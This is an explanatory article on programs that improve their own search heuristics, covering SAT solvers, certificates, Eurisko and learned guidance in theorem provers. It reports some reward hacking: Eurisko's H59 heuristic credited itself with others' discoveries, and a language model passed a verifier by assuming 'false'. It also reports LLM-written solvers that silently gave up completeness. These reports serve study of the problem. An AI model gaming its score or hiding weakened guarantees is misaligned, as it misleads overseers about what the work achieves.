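# When AI systems improve their own search heuristics: gains, compounding and correctness

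## Search heuristics, and how a program can improve its own

A search heuristic is a rule that decides which option a search program tries next, without guaranteeing that the choice is good. Theorem provers, circuit checkers, timetabling software and compilers (which translate source code into machine code) have far more possibilities than they could examine one by one. A good heuristic can let a program find an answer in a second when it would otherwise find none. For decades people wrote these rules by hand. AI systems now learn or rewrite many of them, and some of those systems depend on the rules they rewrite.

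Programs that improve their own search heuristics are small cases of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system becomes better at making itself better. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Researchers can measure it in search programs, because they can time the programs and often check their answers. The same three questions apply to each of the eight cases below, which run from 1976 to 2026: how large was the gain, did one improvement make the next easier, and did the answers stay correct?

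### The satisfiability problem

The role of a heuristic is easiest to see in the Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT). A SAT formula is a list of clauses. Each clause joins true-or-false variables with "or", and any of them may be negated, as in (a or not b). The problem is to determine whether some choice of values makes every clause true. If so, the formula is satisfiable; otherwise it is unsatisfiable.

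Many practical problems translate into this form. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) lists hardware and software verification, planning and software dependencies among the uses, along with long-standing open problems in combinatorics. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, and nobody has found a method that is fast on every formula. Solvers can nevertheless handle many large formulas from industry. Fichte and colleagues describe an experiment that compared 20-year-old solvers on new computers with modern solvers on 20-year-old computers, and they conclude that better algorithms contributed more to this progress than better hardware.

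The classic backtracking method, DPLL (after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland), picks a variable, gives it a value and works out the consequences. When all but one of the entries in a clause are false, the remaining entry must be true. Repeating this step until nothing more follows is called unit propagation. If every entry in some clause turns out false, the branch has failed, and the solver goes back and tries the other value. If every branch fails, the formula is unsatisfiable. DPLL doesn't specify which variable to pick next, so a branching heuristic makes that choice.

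### One formula, two orders

Consider four clauses over two variables:

1. (a or b)
2. (a or not b)
3. (not a or b)
4. (not a or not b)

Each clause excludes one of the four combinations of a and b, so together they are unsatisfiable. If we add ten variables, x1 to x10, each occurring in a single clause of the form (xi or a or b), the formula remains unsatisfiable because extra clauses only add constraints.

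A solver that starts with the variable *a* finishes after only two failed branches. If *a* is true, clause 3 forces *b* to be true, and clause 4 is then false. If *a* is false, clause 1 forces *b* to be true, and clause 2 is then false.

A solver that starts with the x variables takes much longer. Setting x1 to true satisfies its clause, and setting it to false leaves (a or b), which the formula already contains. Neither value forces the value of another variable or causes a failure, so the solver moves on to x2, and so on to x10. It works through all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of x values and repeats the same two failures over a and b under each, which makes 2,048 failed branches. Each further x variable doubles the count, so with thirty of them the solver goes through more than two billion failed branches to reach the same answer, "unsatisfiable".

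The contrast depends on a deliberately simple solver. Many solvers also use pure-literal elimination, which fixes any variable that occurs only in un-negated form (or only in negated form) at the value that satisfies its clauses. This would fix all ten x variables immediately. Modern solvers also learn clauses by recording the reason for a failure as a new clause. After its first failure with a set to true, such a solver would record that a must be false whatever the x values are, and it would finish at the second failure. *An Exponential Separation between Deterministic CDCL and DPLL Solvers* (2026) proves that a clause-learning solver needs only polynomial time on a family of formulas known as the ordering principle, while plain backtracking takes exponentially longer. Branching order still matters in solvers that learn clauses, but showing this takes a formula that is harder to follow.

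Solvers choose variables by rule of thumb because finding the best one is at least as hard as solving the formula. *UNSAT Solver Synthesis via Monte Carlo Forest Search* (Cameron, Hartford and colleagues, 2022) cites a result that finding the best first variable for DPLL is NP-hard. The paper also notes that running time is the number of branches multiplied by the time each decision takes. A rule that reduces the number of branches can still slow the program down, so SAT solvers have mostly favoured rules that are quick to compute. One of these, VSIDS, does little more than track how often each variable turns up in the analysis of failures, and it stayed among the best for two decades. When a new rule is claimed to reduce the number of branches, its running time needs to be checked too.

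### Rules that can change the answer

A program is sound if every answer it gives is correct. It is complete if it eventually finds an answer whenever one exists. The solver in the example is sound and complete with either order, since the order affects only how long it takes.

A rule that stops the search early can make a solver unsound. Suppose a solver stops after one failed branch and reports "unsatisfiable". On the formula above, it happens to be right. But if we delete clause 4 and the solver tries a = false first, clauses 1 and 2 again produce a failure, and the solver reports "unsatisfiable" even though setting both a and b to true satisfies every remaining clause. If it reported "unknown" instead, it would be incomplete but still sound. The SAT Competition's *Output Format*, which sets the rules for solvers' output in the field's main contest, permits three answers: satisfiable,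 unsatisfiable and unknown.

When a language model adds a heuristic to a solver, the program may still find the right answer or may start to miss it, but both changes look like "adding a heuristic" to the person who asked for a faster program. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) compares solvers that models wrote for combinatorial problems with and without a request for heuristics. Some of the programs gave CP-SAT, a constraint solver, a poor starting guess as a soft hint. This did not affect the answers, because CP-SAT kept searching beyond the hint. Other programs, written in plain Python, replaced a complete search with local search or capped the number of iterations, without warning that they might now miss the answer. The study found this silent loss of completeness in 16.2 per cent of cases. In its worst regression on a single problem, correctness fell from 0.826 to 0.087 because a rule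 that steered the search quickly towards a local optimum also kept it there.

### A better solution, a better heuristic, a better improver

The improver is the program, language model or agent that proposes such changes. It usually works in an improvement loop, in which it proposes a change, tests it, and keeps it if the score goes up. What can happen next depends greatly on what the loop improves.

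At the lowest level, the loop finds a better solution to one problem, such as a shorter timetable or a proof of one theorem, and the gain is limited to that problem. A better heuristic helps with every later problem of the same kind. For example, Cameron and colleagues trained a neural network to choose the first few branching variables and left the rest to an existing solver, because the network was too slow to run at every step. On problems from a US auction of radio spectrum, the combination cut running time by 28 per cent compared with a strong conventional solver. But this did not improve the procedure used to train the network. Likewise, discovering that a should come before x1 avoids 2,046 failed branches but doesn't make anyone better at discovering such rules.

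The highest level is a better improver, which produces better changes in the next round. Gödel machines, a theoretical design for programs that rewrite themselves once they have proved the rewrite worthwhile, are at this level. Improvements compound when earlier ones make the system better at producing later ones. Only a better improver, or a better heuristic that the improver itself uses, can have this effect. For example, a better branching rule would compound if the improver used the SAT solver to test its proposals, because faster tests would let it try more of them in the same time.

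A rising score does not establish compounding, and may not even establish improvement. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) shows this with a simple calculation. Suppose that every proposal in a loop is worthless, that measured scores differ only by random noise, and that the loop keeps any proposal that beats the current record. After 99 proposals, it will on average have accepted about four, and if the noise follows a bell curve, the recorded score will have risen by about 2.5 standard deviations. A held-out test, on problems that played no part in choosing the changes, reveals that true performance has not improved.

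Real gains can also mislead, because the system and its improver usually change together. In another of their examples, any improver gains 0.1 points from starting point A and 0.8 from starting point B. A run that moves from A to B seems to accelerate, even though its improver is no better. Conversely, gains shrink as a system nears the best achievable score, which can hide improvements in the improver.

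To test whether a new improver is better than the old one, researchers can give both the same starting system, task and budget, then compare the resulting systems on a held-out test. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds the sensible condition that the new improver must achieve a positive gain, since it could otherwise win merely by doing less damage than the old one.

Few researchers run this test. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claim a better improver, 23 report some related comparison, but only 4 compare an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points on equal budgets. In one of the four, on a system called MetaRSI, researchers made two copies of a released system. The original improver added 4.9 points to one copy, and the updated improver added 7.2 to the other. That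 is good evidence of a better improver over a single step. Chen and colleagues use the word "compounding" only when the advantage keeps growing over a series of such tests.

### What keeps the answers correct

A program can still be trustworthy when the improver that changes it is unreliable or exploits weaknesses in its own score, provided something prevents bad changes from producing wrong answers.

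A heuristic is safest when it only orders legal steps, as in the toy example. *A Formalism for Optimal Search with Dynamic Heuristics (Extended Version)* (2025) proves a general search algorithm sound while leaving open the order in which it explores, so even an absurd ordering rule cannot produce a false answer. Completeness can be harder to prove. *Constraint Learning for Non-confluent Proof Search* (2026) treats the soundness of its theorem-proving method as trivial, because the method applies only inference rules already known to be sound. Completeness needs a separate proof, because the method also learns constraints that prune the search, and a faulty constraint could remove the only proof. Soundness is no longer guaranteed if the improver is allowed to edit the code that defines a legal step.

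Where an improver has that much freedom, each answer can carry a certificate: evidence, such as a proof, that a separate program called a checker can verify. For a satisfiable formula the assignment itself will do. "Unsatisfiable" is harder, and organisers of the early solver competitions had no way to verify it directly. They could only look for a rival solver with a satisfying assignment. Today a solver can write out a proof. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, happens to use the same four clauses as the toy example to explain the format, and refutes them in two steps:

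- Add the clause (a), citing clauses 1 and 2. If a were false, clause 1 would force b to be true and clause 2 would fail.
- Add the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy, citing the new clause and clauses 3 and 4. Since a is true, clause 3 forces b to be true and clause 4 fails.

The checker only follows the citations and does not search, so it can be small enough for its developers to prove it correct. The x variables never appear in the certificate. If the solver had logged all 2,048 of its failures, the certificate would be much longer, but the checker would still accept it.

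The SAT Competition requires main-track entrants to supply such proofs and disqualifies a solver for one wrong answer or wrong certificate (*Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*). A drawback of these certificates is their size. In *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT*, Czerner, Esparza and colleagues (2026) report that the largest ones at recent competitions approach a terabyte.

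Certificates let users trust the checker instead of the solver, but checkers have bugs too. Philipp found three checkers that accepted "proofs" that satisfiable formulas were unsatisfiable. One of them, lrat-check, accepted an empty clause with no supporting citations. Philipp also found that a solver, Sundance, ignored some commands in its input and then produced a valid proof about a different problem from the user's. A checker can catch this kind of error only if it reads the original problem itself.

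A single proof can cover every use of a heuristic, which matters when the correctness of the answer depends on the heuristic. Route-finding and planning programs often estimate the remaining cost from each point and explore the most promising point first. If the estimate never exceeds the true cost, the heuristic is admissible, and the standard method, A*, returns a cheapest plan. Suppose one route costs 5 in total and another costs 4, but the heuristic estimates the remaining cost of the cheaper route at 10. A* then returns the route that costs 5 as the cheapest. *LeanPlan* (2026) guards against this by requiring a language model that writes a planning heuristic to also prove that it is admissible, and the proof assistant Lean checks the proof.

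In many settings there is no such proof, only tests and scores. A test suite covers only the inputs somebody thought to include, and a benchmark measures a stand-in for what its designers care about. An improver under pressure to raise a score may do so without achieving what the score was meant to measure, a failure known as reward hacking. Even a formal tool can be exploited if the improver controls part of its input. Philipp cites a language model that learned to satisfy a program verifier by inserting the assumption "false", from which any conclusion follows. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) rank the signals that guide improvement loops, from formal verifiers at the top to a model's unaided assessment of itself at the bottom. They observe that the strength of demonstrated self-improvement follows the same order. If that is right,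 dependable checking both catches errors and helps later rounds of improvement, because a loop that keeps false improvements has less to build on.

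## Eurisko: heuristics that rewrote heuristics

Eurisko is the earliest of the eight cases. It succeeded AM (Automated Mathematician), a program that Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote in the mid-1970s to build new mathematical concepts out of old ones. Eurisko could also change the heuristics that guided it. Simulated trials, running scores and Lenat's own judgement, rather than a formal checker, determined which changes were kept.

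### Why AM stalled

AM started with 115 concepts from set theory, such as equality and union, and 243 heuristics. One heuristic was to look for examples of any new concept, and another was to generalise a concept that had very few. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), an article based partly on an interview with Lenat, describes how AM reached prime numbers. AM had already built multiplication out of operations on sets. A heuristic for studying inverses led it from multiplication to divisors, and one for studying extreme cases then led it to numbers with only two divisors.

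Johnson reports that after AM's first 200 or so discoveries, the share of good concepts fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10 per cent, and the program was defining such things as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat concluded that the heuristics suited sets, while AM had moved on to arithmetic and number theory. He added some new heuristics by hand, and the share of good concepts rose slightly.

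The next step was a program that could find such heuristics itself. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes the cycle that AM followed: gather examples, look for patterns, form conjectures and make new definitions. For Eurisko, Lenat added two steps to the cycle, forming new heuristics from experience and, more rarely, changing the format in which the program stored its knowledge.

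### Units, slots and worth

Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes how Eurisko kept each concept in a record called a unit, whose fields were called slots. Heuristics were units too, with "if" slots for the conditions under which they applied, "then" slots for the actions to take, and other slots for records of past performance. A heuristic for generalising concepts could therefore generalise another heuristic.

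Each unit had a numerical worth between 0 and 1,000. The energy gun, a weapon in a war game, started at 500. Its worth fell to 100 after dozens of simulated battles showed that a ship with enough armour was immune to it. A separate number measured how useful the unit had been to Eurisko's own work. For the energy gun, this number fell from 500 to 400 after the program spent time looking for analogies between energy guns and other weapons and found nothing interesting.

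Each topic had an agenda that listed pending tasks and the reasons that set their priority. Eurisko chose a topic, took a promising task from its agenda and ran the heuristics that seemed relevant. It then recorded the time spent and the results. If the task failed, Eurisko usually put it back on the agenda, along with new tasks that might help it succeed.

One change to a heuristic that Lenat calls H12 went as follows:

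1. H12 had a long record of success. Another heuristic recommended generalising any operator with such a record, so "generalise H12" went on an agenda.
2. One of H12's slots held a quick test of whether the heuristic might be relevant, made up of conditions joined by AND. Eurisko created a variant, H12′, with OR in place of AND.
3. H12′ passed the quick test much more often, but it turned out to be truly relevant no more often than H12, and the test was no faster.
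4. Eurisko deleted H12′ and wrote several rules that would have prevented it. They were never to replace AND with OR in an "if" slot of a heuristic, never to generalise the quick-test slot, and never to change the main connective in any slot.
5. Such rules were likely to be too sweeping, so Eurisko followed each of them only some of the time and kept score. In the end it retained the rule about AND and OR, and a variant of the rule about the quick-test slot.

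In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat calls heuristics "compiled hindsight", which fits this episode. H12 ended up unchanged, but Eurisko gained a rule for avoiding one kind of bad edit to heuristics, which counts as a small improvement to the way it improves them. Lenat gives no figures for how much the rule helped with later edits.

### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success came in a tournament based on the science-fiction game Traveller, in which each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet. A ship had about 50 parameters, a fleet could contain 100 ships, and the rules filled more than a hundred pages. Lenat described the game to Eurisko in 146 hand-written units and supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships. This fleet was similar to the one the game's designers had judged best using a mathematical model.

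Eurisko made changes to fleets and simulated battles between them. After each battle it compared the two designs, proposed rules that would have favoured the winner, and tested them against earlier battles or new fleets. The changes were random at first, but the rules that survived testing then limited which changes the program tried. Johnson gives a total of about 10,000 battles. Lenat reports 1,300 hours of computing time, which is consistent with that total because a battle took between 2 and 30 minutes.

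Eurisko's 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most rivals brought about twenty ships, each with one enormous gun. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire destroyed 15 of Eurisko's ships and 5 of the enemy's, which left 81 against 15. After five exchanges, the enemy had no ships left. The fleet also included a tiny, agile ship that ordinary weapons could not hit. Eurisko had found this design by accident, when a lifeboat was the only survivor of a losing fleet.

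Eurisko's fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and again in 1982. Each morning Lenat had gone through the program's overnight results, removed heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He split the credit for the wins "about 60/40%" in his own favor and added that neither he nor the program could have won alone. The runner-up in 1981 had a similar but less extreme fleet, so a human player could have found the winning approach.

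Many of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so that the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Lenat doubted that much of this would apply to real navies, but the loopholes were improvements because the aim was to win the game under its published rules.

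The organisers changed the rules for 1982, which made many of the old designs illegal or useless. Some general heuristics still worked, including one that favoured nearly extreme designs over fully extreme ones. Eurisko used it to quickly design a ship with practically no defences, which had a key role in the new fleet. Lenat told Johnson that the final rules came out only a week or so before the tournament, too late for a search as long as the first year's.

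This is the best evidence that earlier improvements in Eurisko made later ones easier. It is far from a controlled test, because Lenat does not report running a fresh copy of Eurisko on the 1982 rules. He also had another year of experience, and by his own estimate he had contributed more than half of the first win.

Lenat said in his interview with Johnson that the organisers threatened to end the tournament if Eurisko won a third time, and this is a popular part of the story. In his own paper, revised in October 1982, he mentions only further rule changes for 1983 and looks forward to "the new challenge".

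### Chip design and other fields

Lenat also applied Eurisko to three-dimensional computer chips. The program assembled small regions of material into devices, worked out how they would behave and looked for useful functions. It soon reproduced standard components such as the MOSFET transistor. Lenat explains that these were short expressions in the vocabulary his team had supplied. James Gibbons, the project's chip expert, thought this level of detail was too fine, so the team switched to describing devices by the paths along which current flows.

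Heuristics that favoured symmetry then produced a compact device that computes the logical functions NAND and OR at the same time. About one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting, and the search took roughly ten times as much computing time as the fleet designs. Some results were less practical. Johnson mentions a memory cell that, according to Lenat, would work most efficiently on the surface of a Möbius strip.

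Eurisko did less well in mathematics. In about 500 hours it considered a thousand new concepts, and 200 proved interesting. Eleven of these were valuable heuristics. One was to look for a fast way to compute an inverse function before using it even once. But Eurisko found no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory, and Lenat suggested that mathematicians had left little there for simple methods to find.

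None of these results shows how much the learned heuristics added, because Lenat does not compare them with runs that lacked learned heuristics. He comes closest in a simulation of biological evolution, which made almost no progress with random mutations but progressed rapidly once heuristics guided them, though he gives no numbers for the difference.

### A heuristic that took credit for others' work

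One of the first heuristics Eurisko created, H59, quickly rose to almost the maximum worth. Lenat and his colleagues could not see why, so they monitored it closely. Whenever a new conjecture of high worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. In Johnson's slightly different account, the heuristic picked out the concepts with the highest worth and entered its name in their "creator" slots.

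This is an early case of reward hacking. Ordinary safeguards could not stop it because Eurisko's heuristics had full access to the program's code and could have changed the safeguards too. Lenat eventually set aside "a small 'meta-level' of protected code" that the rest of the system could not modify.

Eurisko also created a heuristic for deleting all machine-made heuristics, on the premise that they were terrible. This heuristic was itself machine-made and was among the first that Eurisko deleted, which Lenat attributed to luck.

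Eurisko also made incorrect changes to its own code. In the programming language Lisp, EQUAL tests whether two things have the same contents, while the faster EQ tests whether they are the same object in memory, so EQ can treat two identical lists as different. Eurisko formed the heuristic that EQ should replace EQUAL wherever possible, and it applied this to parts of its own program. Most of the replacements introduced bugs, though a few changes of this general kind were improvements. Lenat had also hoped that Eurisko would improve the code that controlled its main loop, but he reports that this "has always resulted in bugs".

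### Why progress slowed

Lenat first tried to find new heuristics by applying AM's heuristics to one another, but the results were nearly always useless. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown attribute this failure to representation, the form in which a program stores its concepts.

AM stored the definition of each mathematical concept as a short piece of Lisp code. The definition of a set of sets, for example, checked that an object was a set and that each of its elements was a set. Replacing "set" with "list" gives the definition of a list of lists, another sensible concept. Lisp is so close to mathematics that small changes like this often produced something meaningful, but they worked less well as AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. The heuristics were even harder to change, because the code for their conditions or actions could run to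 more than a page, and a small edit usually ruined it.

In Eurisko, Lenat divided this code among many specialised slots. The average piece shrank from 60 lines to 3, and small edits began to produce useful heuristics again. But the program needed new kinds of slot as it moved into new fields, about one for every seven heuristics it found. Eurisko could create some of these itself. When its chip designs grew to dozens or hundreds of parts, it replaced the "parts" slot with separate slots for gates, wires and other components. Lenat says this happened rarely, although he considered it one of the most important things Eurisko could do.

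Improving heuristics also took a lot of effort. Lenat estimated that testing a heuristic took about ten times as much work as testing an ordinary concept, because the program might have to create and test a dozen concepts to judge the heuristic.

While reimplementing parts of AM and Eurisko at MIT, Haase (1987, *Discovery Systems*) found a further obstacle. AM had arrived at numbers through an operation called CANONIZE, which turned all collections of the same size into one standard object. The operation recognised only a few built-in ways of altering a list and could not work on the objects it produced, so AM used it only once. Haase concluded that a discovery program stalls unless it can build further concepts from its new ones, and compounding depends on the same condition.

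In *Lenat's AM program*, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich (1987) doubted that anyone had yet explained AM. He noted that Lenat had offered three explanations in turn for why it stalled: a lack of new heuristics, the wrong representation and, by 1987, a lack of common-sense knowledge. No one had rigorously tested any of them. Dietterich suspected that AM's ways of combining concepts produced so much interesting mathematics that a brute-force search would have found it with a manageable amount of extra computation. Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, had already used brute force to rediscover many of AM's concepts, including multiplication and logarithms. If Dietterich was right, AM's heuristics contributed much less than Lenat had first thought.

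### The missing code

Other researchers had trouble settling such questions because Lenat had not published the code. In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) criticised the program as an example of a wider problem in AI research. They found its techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance" and argued that such work gives later researchers no stable base to build on.

Lenat and Brown's paper was also a reply to this criticism, which appeared earlier in the same volume of *Artificial Intelligence*. Lenat conceded that his thesis contained inconsistencies and that he should have provided the code. He maintained that AM's control program was as simple as he had described, and that the complexity was in the heuristics. He also acknowledged that the code behind loose terms such as "similar to" and "not often" contained much heuristic knowledge about mathematics. AM therefore started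 with more human guidance than its 243 listed heuristics.

Lenat later said he had kept no copy of AM or Eurisko. In November 2023, after his death, a programmer searched for file names given in his thesis and found both programs, along with files related to Traveller, in a public archive of Stanford's old computer system. A password had protected the files while Lenat was alive, according to White_Flame's *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. Another programmer, seveno4, has since released *EURISKO*, a nearly unchanged version of the code that runs on a modern revival of Lenat's Lisp system.

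Historians can now check Lenat's descriptions against a working program. If the Traveller files are complete, they could also repeat the fleet search without the learned heuristics to measure how much they contributed. The edits Lenat made in the mornings would be harder to reproduce.

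## Theorem provers that learn from their own proofs

Eurisko evaluated its heuristics using simulated battles and running scores. A theorem prover has a stricter standard to learn from, because a program can check whether a finished proof follows the rules of logic. Over the past decade, researchers have used this check to build improvement loops in which the prover attempts a large set of problems, a learning program trains on the prover's successful proofs, and the prover tries again with better guidance. The method became established first in automatic provers for first-order logic, and later in language models that write proofs for Lean.

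### The given-clause loop

E and Vampire, two of the strongest automatic provers, work by contradiction. They negate the conjecture, add the axioms, turn everything into clauses and look for a contradiction. Unlike the clauses in a SAT formula, these can contain variables that stand for any object, so even a short list of clauses can have infinitely many consequences. Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving*, give an example with three clauses:

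1. P(0)
2. not P(x) or P(s(x))
3. not P(0)

If s(x) is the number after x, the clauses mean that 0 has some property P, that if a number has P, so does the next, and that 0 does not have P. Clauses 1 and 3 contradict each other.

E and Vampire search for such contradictions with the given-clause loop. The prover keeps two sets of clauses, those it has processed and those still waiting, and repeats three steps:

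1. Pick one waiting clause, called the given clause.
2. Combine it with the processed clauses in every way that the inference rules allow.
3. Move it to the processed set, and add the new clauses to the waiting set.

The loop ends when the prover derives the empty clause, which is a contradiction, or when it runs out of time or clauses. If the prover picks clause 1 and then clause 3, it finishes at once. If it picks clause 2 instead of clause 3, it derives P(s(0)). Picking that clause gives P(s(s(0))), and the prover can continue this way indefinitely without ever picking clause 3.

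The heuristic is the rule for choosing which clause to process next. Provers traditionally rank clauses by weight, which is roughly the number of symbols, and by age. They keep one queue for each measure and alternate between the queues in a fixed ratio, which is 1:1 in Vampire's default strategy. Suda (2025), in *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement*, notes that a perfect rule would pick only clauses that end up in the proof, but computing it would be as hard as finding the proof. Real searches process thousands of clauses and generate millions, most of them useless.

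### Learning which clause to pick

A successful search shows which of the clauses a prover picked were useful. *ENIGMA* (2017) introduced a way for E to learn from this. After each proof, E labels the picked clauses that appear in the proof as positive examples and the others as negative. A learning program then trains a model to tell the two kinds apart, and E uses the model to rank clauses in later searches. The model usually chooses about half the given clauses, and E's older heuristic chooses the rest.

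In *Hammering Mizar by Learning Clause Guidance*, Jakubův and Urban (2019) ran this loop on 57,880 problems from the library of Mizar, a proof assistant, allowing ten seconds for each. Their model was a set of 200 decision trees that took syntactic patterns in the clause and the conjecture as input. In every round they trained it on all the proofs found so far.

Kaliszyk and colleagues had already tried a related loop on a different kind of prover. Their system, rlCoP, builds a proof as a tree, one step at a time, and treats each step like a move in a board game. It learns to estimate which step is likely to lead to a proof (the policy) and how promising a partial proof is (the value). They trained it on 29,272 Mizar problems and tested it on 3,252 others.

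| Round | ENIGMA: problems solved, of 57,880 | rlCoP: unseen problems solved, of 3,252 |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 14,933 | 804 |
| 1 | 20,366 | 1,354 |
| 2 | 22,839 | 1,519 |
| 3 | 23,467 | 1,566 |
| 4 | 23,753 | 1,595 |
| 5 | – | 1,624 |
| 6 | – | 1,586 |
| 7 | – | 1,582 |
| 8 | – | 1,591 |
| 9 | – | 1,577 |
| 10 | – | 1,621 |

ENIGMA's first round added 5,433 solved problems, and its fourth added 286. In a longer experiment on 10,000 randomly chosen problems, the gains fell from 717 in the first round to 16 in the fifth, then rose slightly to 38 and 52 in the next two rounds. rlCoP stopped improving after round five.

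These are still large gains. In its best round, rlCoP solved 42.1 per cent more unseen problems than mlCoP, a conventional prover of the same type, which solved 1,143. Choosing the best of ten rounds by test score slightly overstates rlCoP's performance, although round ten was within three problems of the best. A more serious objection is that both provers had the same number of inference steps, while the learned guidance made each step about four times slower. But even with twenty times as many steps, mlCoP solved only 13,952 problems across the training and test sets, against 16,027 for rlCoP in round five.

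Jakubův and Urban tested ENIGMA on the same library it was trained on, so some of its gain could have come from memorised proofs. In *MizAR 60 for Mizar 50* (2023), Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues tested a later version on 13,370 theorems from 242 new Mizar articles, which included terminology absent from its training data. It proved 58.2 per cent more of these theorems than standard E did, slightly above its 56.1 per cent advantage on the old library.

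People also kept improving the learner. After round four, Jakubův and Urban trained deeper decision trees on the same proofs, and the number of solved problems rose from 23,753 to 25,397. This gain was nearly six times that of the previous round, but training took almost 12 days of processor time instead of about 5. Jakubův and colleagues also describe a long campaign that raised the share of the library with an automatic proof from 65.65 per cent in June 2020 to 75.53 per cent in September 2021. The loop eventually trained on more than three million proofs, but the researchers also added other provers, new filters and ways to shorten the list of axioms, so the results do not show how far the loop would have got alone.

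### Learned guidance in Vampire

*Vampire With a Brain Is a Good ITP Hammer* (2021) describes an earlier model for Vampire that evaluated a clause only by how the prover had derived it. Suda's newer neural network processes the whole problem once at the start, then scores each new clause by both its derivation and its structure, which are richer versions of age and weight. A single queue sorted by this score replaces the two conventional ones.

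Suda tested the network on TPTP, a library of problems from many fields, collected over several decades. Most earlier attempts at learned guidance had failed on TPTP because its problems vary so much. With about ten seconds per problem, Vampire's default strategy solved 46.3 per cent of the 15,000 training problems. After 24 rounds, which took about a day on a large server, the guided version solved 56.2 per cent. On the problems Suda had held out, the guided version solved 17.8 per cent more problems than the default, and a refined training run raised this gain to 20 per cent.

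The network used about a third of the prover's computation, but its better choices made up for this. On test problems that both versions solved, the guided version needed 5.5 times fewer picks on average. In a longer run on the whole library, it also solved 49 problems with no recorded solution by any prover.

Chvalovský, Suda and Urban (2026), in *Teaching Vampire New Tricks*, repeated the experiment with problems from three proof assistants. After 25 rounds, Vampire solved twice as many unseen Mizar problems (3,101 of 5,000, up from 1,543). It also solved 93.5 per cent more unseen problems from Coq, now called Rocq, and 24.7 per cent more from Isabelle. The Coq test was the strictest because its problems came from separate packages. The gain on the Coq training problems was 248.3 per cent, so much of what the network learned did not carry over to the unseen ones.

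The networks' training carried over even less from one library to another. A network trained on one library generally made Vampire perform worse than its default on the others, and further training widened the gap. The one apparent exception, from TPTP to Mizar, disappeared when the researchers removed the Mizar problems that TPTP contains. They suspect that the networks mainly learn to handle how each library's mathematics is translated into clauses, and learn less about proving theorems in general. Similarly, AM's heuristics for sets failed on numbers. A single network trained on all four libraries for 17 days reached at least 95 per cent of the specialised networks' performance on each.

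In practice, provers run many different strategies in turn, which reduces the benefit of learning. Chvalovský and colleagues spent 20 days searching for good strategies with and without neural guidance. With a limit of about ten seconds, a schedule using both kinds covered 12.2 per cent more TPTP problems than one without guidance, but the advantage eventually fell to 4.1 per cent. Learned guidance thus mostly finds proofs sooner that a varied set of conventional strategies would find later, which is still useful when time is short.

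### Sound, but possibly incomplete

A learned score only reorders legal steps, so even a bad one cannot make these provers accept a false theorem. Suda started one training run of Vampire with a random network. Most of the search was wasted, but the proofs Vampire found for easy problems were valid, and after the network was trained on them, Vampire did better than with its default strategy.

Completeness is easier to lose. Suppose a learned score always prefers the newest clause in the three-clause example. The prover derives P(s(0)), P(s(s(0))) and so on forever, never picking clause 3, although the contradiction is one step away. *ProofWatch* (2018) explains that guaranteeing completeness requires fair selection, meaning that no clause waits forever. Picking the oldest waiting clause every so often is enough. Only finitely many clauses can be older than clause 3, so the prover will eventually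 pick it, however badly the learned score ranks it.

ENIGMA's half-and-half arrangement preserves this guarantee if the older heuristic picks some clauses by age. Suda's single queue does not enforce it, since age is only one of the network's inputs. Later versions of ENIGMA postpone new clauses whose parents look like a poor match by putting them in a "freezer". Jakubův and colleagues chose this over deleting the clauses to keep the prover complete, but E opens the freezer only when it has no other clauses waiting. If a problem generates new clauses endlessly, as the example does, a frozen clause could wait forever.

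Kaliszyk and colleagues deliberately gave up completeness. Provers like theirs usually ensure it by trying all shallow proofs before any deeper ones, which is slow when the proof is long. rlCoP, which doesn't search this way, solved 577 test problems that mlCoP missed but failed on 96 that mlCoP solved.

Giving up completeness is worthwhile for most users, because no prover finds every proof in ten seconds anyway. When Chvalovský and colleagues searched for five strong, complementary Vampire strategies, all five used an incomplete rule for selecting literals, the individual entries in a clause. The drawback is that when an incomplete prover runs out of clauses to process, users can't conclude that the conjecture does not follow from the axioms, as they could with a complete prover.

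### Expert iteration and AlphaProof

In Lean, a user builds a proof with tactics, short commands that reduce the current goal to simpler ones. A language model can propose tactics as text instead of choosing them from a fixed list. In expert iteration, a search program tries many of the model's suggestions at each step and finds proofs that the model would miss on its own. The model then trains on the proofs that Lean accepts and guides the next search.

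Early results were modest on miniF2F, a benchmark of school and olympiad mathematics. GPT-f reached 36.6 per cent with expert iteration, and HyperTree Proof Search later reached 41.0 per cent. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) cites both as predecessors of AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's much larger version of the loop.

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. It first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on 300,000 steps from human proofs in Lean. To supply enough problems for the main loop, another language model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into some 80 million formal statements. Many translations were inaccurate, but this did little harm because a mistranslated statement is still a valid exercise. AlphaProof tried to prove some statements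 and disprove others, and learned from every proof or disproof it found.

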